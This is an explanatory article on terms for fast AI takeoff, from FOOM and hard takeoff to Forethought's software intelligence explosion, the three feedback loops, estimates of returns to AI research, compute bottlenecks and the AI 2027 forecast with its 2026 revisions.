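# "Software intelligence explosion" and "industrial explosion": newer terms for fast AI takeoff

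## From "FOOM" and "hard takeoff" to named feedback loops

A software intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion are two hypothetical forms of fast, AI-driven change. In the first, AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and each improved system speeds up the next round of research, all on a fixed stock of computer chips. In the second, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, so physical production grows faster and faster. Since 2025, researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, have described fast change by naming the feedback loop that would drive it.

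In older discussions of the same subject, "takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A "hard" or "fast" takeoff is a very quick one. "FOOM" is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's word for a single AI system improving itself far beyond human ability in a very short time.

### The older words

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". His argument doesn't include a timescale, and he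 used "machine" to cover both the program and the computer.

Speed became a prominent question in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts. The posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). On 1 December, Yudkowsky wrote that AI would probably at some point show "a fast, local increase in capability", or "AI go FOOM". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, and "FOOM" to mean an AI so far ahead of everything else that it could quickly produce technology humans would need decades to develop, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology.

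Yudkowsky reasoned that human inventions such as farming and science make further inventions easier but don't change the brain that produces them. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would also become a better inventor. He compared this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 further neutrons but keeps growing if the average is 1.0006. Similarly, a self-improving AI's abilities would stay flat below some threshold and go FOOM above it.

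Hanson mainly disputed that the takeoff would be "local". Useful tools need thousands of small insights, Hanson argued, and these usually build up across a large community of makers and users, so a small team seldom outruns the world. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose group set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The group showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Hanson also doubted that the feedback loop would be strong enough. A model with only two factors that speed each other up can produce explosive growth, but in real economies dozens of factors interact and growth is nearly always plain exponential. Hanson argued that a foom would require a loop much stronger than the "contrary muting effects".

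Hanson and Yudkowsky never quite agreed on the size of the claim. On 10 December Hanson put it at more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOMs) of growth in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right. He instead described some years to reach a critical point, two to six OOMs from there to nanotechnology, and then some more. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if a FOOM took two years. Within ten days, the timescale attached to the word had gone from hours to years, which suggests that the lead over everyone else mattered more to the argument than the speed.

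In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Yudkowsky's two-year FOOM is a moderate takeoff on that scale. Bostrom also proposed that the rate at which a system gets smarter equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). This formula is helpful for thinking about takeoff but hard to calculate with, since intelligence has no agreed unit.

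Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measured takeoff speed by economic growth instead. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes his 2018 definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Hanson had put the world economy's actual doubling time at about 15 years, which is under 5% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would bring faster world growth than any in living memory.

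Anyone with the statistics can check whether this definition has been met, which is an advantage. But it measures the economy, which may lag behind the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world where AI improves gradually for years while remaining a small part of output, and then becomes most of it almost at once. This would count as "fast" under Christiano's test, even though the technology developed slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, likewise argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that world output is an overrated measure.

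### Six questions in one phrase

The popular sense of "hard takeoff" packs a good deal in. On the Alignment Forum's wiki page *recursive self improvement*, a hard takeoff is an increase in capability that is fast, abrupt and local all at once. Taken apart, the phrase holds at least six questions:

- Which input improves: the software, the design of the chips, or the number of chips?
- How fast is progress when AI first takes over the research?
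- Does progress then speed up, or does it lose steam?
- How far can it go before it runs into a limit?
- Does ability arrive in a sudden jump?
- Does one project pull ahead of everyone else?

Answering one of these six questions settles little about the others. Research might run ten times as fast as today from the first week and then slow down as good ideas get scarce. Or progress might accelerate for a decade without a sudden jump, while a dozen companies stay level with each other. Older writers recognized some of these distinctions. Yudkowsky gave "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions" its own section in a 2013 report, and Hanson's complaint about weak loops was about acceleration. But people could always say "FOOM" without specifying which of the six they meant.

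### Software, compute and ASARA

The newer terms distinguish two sources of AI progress, compute and software. Compute is the computing power developers use to train AI, run it and test new ideas. They get more by spending more money or waiting for better chips. Software is everything else that makes AI better: training algorithms, model structure, data, fine-tuning, prompting, and the tools built around the model.

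Effective compute combines hardware and software progress in one measure by multiplying the compute a developer has by the efficiency gained from better software. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. A laboratory that kept the same chips over that period would have ended up with 44 times the effective compute for that task. The measure works less well for new abilities. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation and giving it a convenient interface, and nobody can say with confidence how many extra chips those changes were equivalent to.

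Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discuss both cases in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They also introduce ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), meaning systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A software intelligence explosion occurs if ASARA arrives and software progress alone is enough to keep AI improving faster and faster while the stock of compute stays fixed. In a later paper that Cunningham quotes, Davidson and Tom Houlden define ASARA differently, as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much thinking.

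Eth and Davidson hold compute fixed to isolate one feedback loop. In reality, chip factories would keep running, so they think an intelligence explosion of some kind may be more likely than their analysis implies.

Eth and Davidson also say explicitly that their argument needs no sudden jump in ability. Ordinary improvements in AI software, of the kind human researchers already make, feed back into the research that produces them, and repeating this loop makes progress fast. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that an AI's development would not be smooth, and many readers took FOOM to mean a breakthrough that turns an unimpressive system into an overwhelming one. Someone who finds such breakthroughs implausible would therefore still need a separate reason to reject the feedback argument. Eth and Davidson conclude that if the loop is strong enough, the first ASARA could lead to dramatically more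 advanced AI within months.

### Three loops, three explosions

Nine days before that paper, Forethought published *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops by the input that improves: software, chip technology or chip production. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML and so gets better chips to run on. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, handling every step from mining the raw materials onwards.

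They expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies hold the data on how their own staff do it. Chip research requires physical experiments and relies on knowledge that specialists outside the AI companies pass from master to apprentice. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. Each loop would keep running when the next one started, so there are three main combinations. The software loop alone might be enough for an explosion. An AI-technology explosion would need the first two loops, and a full-stack explosion would need all three.

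| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Main time lag | Rough odds that progress accelerates | Room to grow in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | about 12 OOMs |
| AI-technology | The above, plus all research on computing hardware | Many months, to fit new technology into factories and print chips | about 75% | about 18 OOMs |
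| Full-stack | The above, plus all labour in building and running chip factories | Years, to build new factories | about 90% | about 23 OOMs |

The odds assume full automation and no human obstacles such as regulation or war, so the overall chances are lower. A loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. For software, the paper cites a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That puts the odds of acceleration near even, though the paper's summary calls it "more likely" than not. For hardware, doubling all research inputs has historically brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though doubling only the thinking would bring fewer. Factories are the simplest case, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design tips the balance towards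 acceleration unless raw materials get much harder to extract.

The estimates in the last column are even less certain. For software, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suppose that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 computing operations to train. A human brain learns with roughly 10^24, so matching its efficiency would gain five OOMs, and they guess that software could gain seven more beyond that, "with very wide uncertainty". Chip technology adds about six, if engineers approach the minimum energy that ordinary computation physically requires. Chip production adds about five using energy captured on Earth, and a further nine if solar collectors in space captured all the sun's output. If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have lately, the 12 OOMs from software would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

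More distant limits also allow faster progress, because it has longer to accelerate before reaching them. The paper suggests a theoretical ceiling of effective compute doubling every day or so, compared with about every three months at the time of writing. It also acknowledges that the division into exactly three loops is somewhat arbitrary. For example, Nvidia's new chip designs can often go straight into production, while ASML's improved machines must first be built and installed.

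The paper describes three scenarios and treats all of them as fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology are too weak to sustain acceleration. A full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast, because the physical limits are so far off. In the bumpy one, a quick software explosion ends after about three orders of magnitude, and the later explosions start somewhat slowly before becoming extremely fast. In the rapid one, software gains six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI shortens the lags in chip research and factory building so much that the next explosion begins before the first has visibly slowed. The older labels fit the first two scenarios badly. For example, a takeoff that starts at the pace of the early 2020s and later becomes extremely fast is slow or hard depending on when one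 looks.

The taxonomy also bears on Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky over whether takeoff would be "local", because who gains the lead depends on which feedback loop drives it. A software explosion would favour whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms, which suggests the United States, where most AI compute is located, and possibly a single company. An AI-technology explosion would give leverage to countries in the semiconductor supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would also involve mining, construction and energy. It would spread power most widely and favour countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. This is closer to Hanson's picture of many parties who need each other. That picture fits the rapid scenario less well, because one company could have a commanding lead before the factories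 begin to matter.

### The words in 2026

Writers still use the older terms alongside the new ones. Most terms in Cunningham's list, which runs from Good to June 2026, appear only once. "Intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" are among the few that later writers took up, and "software intelligence explosion" and "ASARA" have now been taken up too. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used a competing term, "software-only singularity", for much the same loop on a fixed stock of compute.

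The term "recursive self-improvement" has, if anything, become looser. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic used it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. That same month, Clark distinguished in his newsletter between a "maximalist" version like this and a "prosaic" one, in which AI labs become more productive at a compounding rate. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) uses the term most broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

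Forecasters still use "takeoff", and the AI 2027 team called its 2025 forecast of progress to superintelligence a takeoff forecast. "FOOM" is the most dated of the terms. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) uses it for a scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute, and says people commonly discussed this scenario a decade or two ago. Byrnes still finds it fairly credible, but thinks the vast majority of safety researchers place it between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

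The new terms are not fully precise either. Many of the models behind them track how efficiently AI uses its chips, so their equations describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests "labour explosion" as the more precise name and leaves modelling the rise in intelligence itself to future work.

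## How AI could speed up its own software research

Researchers at an AI company think of a better algorithm, test it on the company's chips, and build whatever works into the next model. AI has started to take over parts of this work. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which wasn't true a year earlier.

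Suppose AI takes over all of it, so that ASARA exists. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished a training run can use the same chips to run many copies. In their Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson put the number at hundreds of thousands in early 2025 and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. Those copies might be slow at first. If each needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them do the work of only a few thousand experts. But better software also reduces the time each copy needs.

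When the AI copies find a better algorithm, the same chips can run more copies or smarter ones, so the workforce grows. But the easy improvements run out, so each new one takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### A toy model

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two copies. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and one and a half times as many in the other.

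| Doubling of efficiency | Copies at work | Papers needed, rising 3-fold | Months | Papers needed, rising 1.5-fold | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

In both versions, ideas get harder to find and the workforce doubles with each doubling of efficiency. If the work needed triples each time, it grows faster than the workforce and progress fizzles out. If it grows by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The times (2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on) add up to 8 months, so in theory the AI becomes infinitely efficient at month 8. Eth and Davidson don't expect this, because physical limits would slow progress at some point.

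They express the balance between the two effects as r, the returns to software R&D, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times the work of the last, total research eventually triples with each doubling too. Tripling is about 1.58 doublings, so r is 1/1.58, or about 0.63. In the faster version, r is about 1.7. When r is exactly 1, each doubling takes twice the work of the last but has twice as many copies working on it, so the doubling time stays the same.

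Progress can be fast even in a fizzle, where each doubling takes longer than the last. If software doubles in the first month after ASARA arrives and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings give a 30-fold improvement in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to the recent yearly pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

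### From the toy model to a forecast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, turns this into a forecast. They start from an equation economists use for technology in general. Research effort drives progress, but people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work (λ), and ideas get harder to find as software improves (β). Research effort combines thinking with compute for experiments, and α is the weight on thinking. Because AI does the thinking, its amount rises in step with the level of software, S. With compute fixed, the growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λα − β). Writing p for λα and r for λα/β gives a rule for how long each doubling takes:

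next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress would double if the amount of parallel labour doubled overnight. If p = 1, twice the workers make progress twice as fast, as in the toy model, and the rule gives the toy model's factors of 1.5 and 0.75. Davidson and Houlden's median for p is only 0.3, which is 0.6 for duplicated work times 0.5 for the weight on thinking. A low p makes acceleration gentler but doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. With r = 1.7, each doubling takes 92% as long as the last if p = 0.3, compared with 75% if p = 1.

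Davidson and Houlden's best data on r come from Epoch AI, a research group that compared the efficiency of training image-recognition systems with the number of researchers in the field. Efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments to this figure.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
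| Multiply by 2 | Cheaper training also allows smarter AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and added tools bring further gains | about 4 |
| Lower, by judgement | Compute for experiments stops growing | about 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers can no longer exploit ever-larger hardware | about 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | about 1.2 |

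The 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double. Epoch found a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI's 44-fold gain, measured at a fixed level of ability, implies 16 months. Davidson and Houlden take the gap as a sign that some past gains came from algorithms that only work at hardware scales nobody had tried before.

The adjustments roughly cancel, and the result depends heavily on the factor of 2 for smarter AI. Davidson and Houlden chose 2 as a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, the threshold, while 2.5 gives about 1.5. Their range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, implies about a 60% chance that r starts above 1.

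### How fast and how far

For the forecast's starting speed, Davidson and Houlden estimate that ASARA, with its 900-fold increase in thinking, would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This median is lower than the other estimates they considered. In a survey, five AI researchers gave total speed-ups that imply about 10 times for software, or 28 times when they estimated each source of speed-up separately. The growth equation gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden went lower partly because weaker AI would have found some of the easy improvements before ASARA arrived.

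Davidson and Houlden place the limits of software 6 to 16 OOMs beyond ASARA, a range that includes the 12 OOMs in the three-loop paper. Of these, 2 to 6 come from matching human learning and 4 to 10 from going beyond it. One reason to think software could go beyond human learning is that the brain gets little data for its size. It has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, assuming one per second. By the rules of thumb for training language models, a network of that size should get far more. Davidson and Houlden admit that this part involves a lot of guesswork. In their simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

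They then ran many simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. A year of progress here means what software and compute together produce in a year at recent rates. They attribute half of that to software, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. For comparison, going from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took about three years.

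Most of this speed comes from the initial jump. At the median values of r and p, the rule makes each doubling only about 3% shorter than the last. Software had been doubling every three months by their measure, so an eightfold speed-up cuts that to about 11 days, and the next doubling is less than half a day shorter. The acceleration also ends early, because r falls from 1.2 towards zero and drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or about two of the median 11 OOMs.

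If the initial speed-up held steady, with no feedback, about 60% of runs using Davidson and Houlden's range would still pass three years of progress in a year, and about 17% would pass ten. The published results are almost the same because, over a full year, the runs that accelerate are roughly offset by the runs that slow down. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. In 12% of the simulations, ten years of progress happen within four months, which a steady speed-up could never produce.

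### Whether fixed compute gets in the way

How much AI could speed up its own software research depends on how much a shortage of chips would slow that research. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, and the number of chips would stay the same while the amount of thinking grew rapidly. Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to account for this.

Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits research output, however much thinking AI supplies. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and both inputs start out equal in amount and importance, no amount of extra thinking can more than double research output. At exactly 1, there is no limit, but extra thinking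 brings diminishing returns. If both inputs are equally important, 100 times the thinking produces 10 times the output. Davidson and Houlden assume a value of exactly 1, which they call an important assumption.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI firms can substitute compute for researchers. They collected 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If firms can easily substitute one for the other, they should have used much more compute per employee.

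Whitfill and Wu's basic version gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that thinking can replace compute quite easily. Their other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a firm can run near the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments. They conclude that an elasticity below 1 makes a software intelligence explosion implausible. It could then happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could set one off without AI.

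The gap between 2.58 and −0.10 comes from a disagreement about whether useful experiments must be near the frontier in scale. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher could run GPT-3-sized experiments. They also argue that small experiments can reveal a lot about large models, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But if researchers need experiments near the frontier, more efficient training doesn't help, because frontier models grow and the experiments have to grow with them. Getting better at learning from small experiments raises the number of useful ones, but in Whitfill and Wu's model this skill has to keep improving to remove the ceiling.

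The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each firm's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that this could badly distort the version based on large experiments, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed. But adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

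According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden reply that it would probably last for at least several. The two sides are closer on how long progress would keep accelerating, since under Davidson and Houlden's median estimates acceleration stops after about two orders of magnitude. Most of the remaining progress in their forecast happens while the pace is slowing.

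### The time it takes to train a new model

Training a leading model can take months, which could also limit how quickly one generation of AI can follow another. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could make a training run three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Some improvements, such as better prompting and tools, don't require a new model at all. Eth and Davidson therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

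Davidson and Houlden tested this by assuming that training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and that each halving uses up one doubling of software. They estimate that in a typical software intelligence explosion, the pace doubles after about five doublings of software, so the extra doubling raises that to six. This barely changes their results. But the test assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter for as long as progress keeps accelerating.

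### Growth models from 2026

The models so far treat all research labour as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that depend on each other. In this model, capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on the tasks AI can already do.

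A software intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. Improving capability alone lets AI do more kinds of work, but the same compute has to be divided among them. Each condition has its own version of r, and both values must be above 1.

Tadepalli's figure for efficiency is 1.07, which is the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance divided by the growth rate of research staff. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI can complete successfully half the time. That length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how METR's test tasks vary in length, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work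 that still needs humans. Tadepalli then removes the part of the trend that came from growing compute and gets 3.45 for capability.

Both figures are very uncertain. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are rough and describe past AI development rather than the present. The more solid result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of runs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ more than tenfold.

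Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's question would remain open even if both conditions held. Other omissions make an explosion look less likely. The model always leaves some tasks to humans, so it can't describe full automation. It also can't describe an explosion driven by AI that is better than any human at choosing what to research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that software improves in isolation. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy funds more research. These links can offset diminishing returns even where software research couldn't do so alone. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years, in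 an explosion that extends beyond software.

Other work makes runaway growth look harder. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions the standard equation's fixed p, which gives the same percentage boost for every doubling of researchers, however many there already are. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design changes and try them out in sequence. A million AI researchers would likewise have to avoid repeating each other's work and combine what they learn.

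Better tools for coordination can raise this limit. If they improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion might be slower, or AI might raise the growth rate once rather than continually. Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and finding the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

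In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord examines how long each pass through the feedback loop takes. Real improvements arrive in steps, after someone has designed, trained and tested a new system, whereas continuous equations like Davidson and Houlden's let improvements feed back instantly. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the length of each step shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If steps have a minimum length, even enormous gains per step can't produce that result. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, and finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as the loop approached machine speed, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off.

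This also limits what anyone can learn from measuring r during an explosion. A value above 1 is evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but later progress depends on returns nobody has observed yet. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long each cycle of their loop takes, particularly for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

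## AI 2027's takeoff assumptions and the evidence of 2026

The forecast behind *AI 2027* starts with four levels of AI ability and estimates how long each step up would take, whereas the models discussed so far start with an equation and then fill it in with data. The scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI takes over the company's coding in March 2027 and is superintelligent by December.

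In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that the coding milestone arrives on that date and that training compute then stops growing. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help. They then shorten that time using the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI help brings as much progress as five weeks without it.

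| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Forecast median | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best coder on AI research tasks, but 30 times as fast and with 30 copies per human researcher | 5 | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
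| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research vastly better than any human | 250 | 95 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task vastly better than any human | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher would take humans 19 years. At a constant multiplier of 25 it would take about nine months, and at 250 about four weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially from 25 to 250, so it reaches about 79 halfway through the step. The first half then takes about 2.7 months and the second about 0.9, for a total of about 3.6 months.

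The median lengths of the three steps add up to about nine months, which leads to December 2027, as in the story. The forecast's median for superintelligence is later, April 2028, because any step could take far longer than its median. The forecast's 80% range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

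### Where the numbers come from

A superhuman coder would write code perhaps 100 times as fast as a company's staff, but experiments would still take time to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore list ways to speed up research with the same chips. Using the chips for one urgent project at a time might make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Running smaller experiments might multiply that speed by 1.2 to 2, and catching bugs early might do so by the same amount. With a few smaller adjustments, they calculate an overall speedup of 5.8 times and settle on an estimate of 5.

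The same method gives 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, but AI 2027 considers that too high and relies mainly on surveys for this milestone. It estimates that researchers working 30 times as fast on the same chips would make progress 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers would triple that, and making them all as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. A loss of diversity would then cut the result roughly in half, to 26. A separate survey of five researchers leads to 24, and AI 2027 settles on 25. The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from a survey of eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who were asked how much faster their company would progress if everyone matched its best researcher rather than its median one.

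The later multipliers depend on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In the same survey, the median answer was that the best researchers' taste would make progress 3.25 times as fast as the median researchers' taste. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps above the best human, which gives another factor of about 10 and a multiplier of 250. This assumes that better taste keeps speeding up progress by as much far beyond the human range.

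The 19-year gap also comes from extrapolation. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI matches the company's median researcher after 10 years' worth of research, and that humans would need 5 more years to make it match the best. That jump increases total research 1.5-fold, from 10 years' worth to 15. Two more jumps at the same ratio would bring the total to about 34 years' worth, which takes another 19 years. If the first jump took 10 years instead of 5, the 19-year gap would become 60 years, and at the same multipliers the AI would cross it in about 11 months rather than 3.6.

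These assumptions imply an r of about 4, compared with Davidson's 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the difference mainly to how each side counts new abilities. Davidson mostly looks at how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. They also consider how much more compute an old algorithm would need to match a new result, which could be a vastly larger factor. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never play as well as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles r to allow for such gains, but they think that isn't enough. They acknowledge that this kind of improvement is harder to measure, which makes the largest disagreement between the two forecasts hard to settle with data.

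### How the forecast changed

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) lets compute grow and treats research taste separately from coding. It tests whether better taste alone would make each doubling of the multiplier faster than the last. Each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before in the April forecast, but it takes 1.2 times as long in the new model's median case, so taste alone can't sustain acceleration in that case. Growing compute and better coding make up some of the difference, and the model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the April median.

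The new model also moved the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, partly because the earlier timeline model had left out diminishing returns to software research. The earlier model also had a bug that inflated its estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

During 2026 the forecasts moved back towards the original scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also changed the model to include the time needed to train software improvements into a new AI, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs.

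Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%. They changed their minds mainly because of new evidence from inside Anthropic.

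### Measurements from inside the companies

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is a combined score on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that this score has climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026),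 a Chinese news report, METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these judgements properly.

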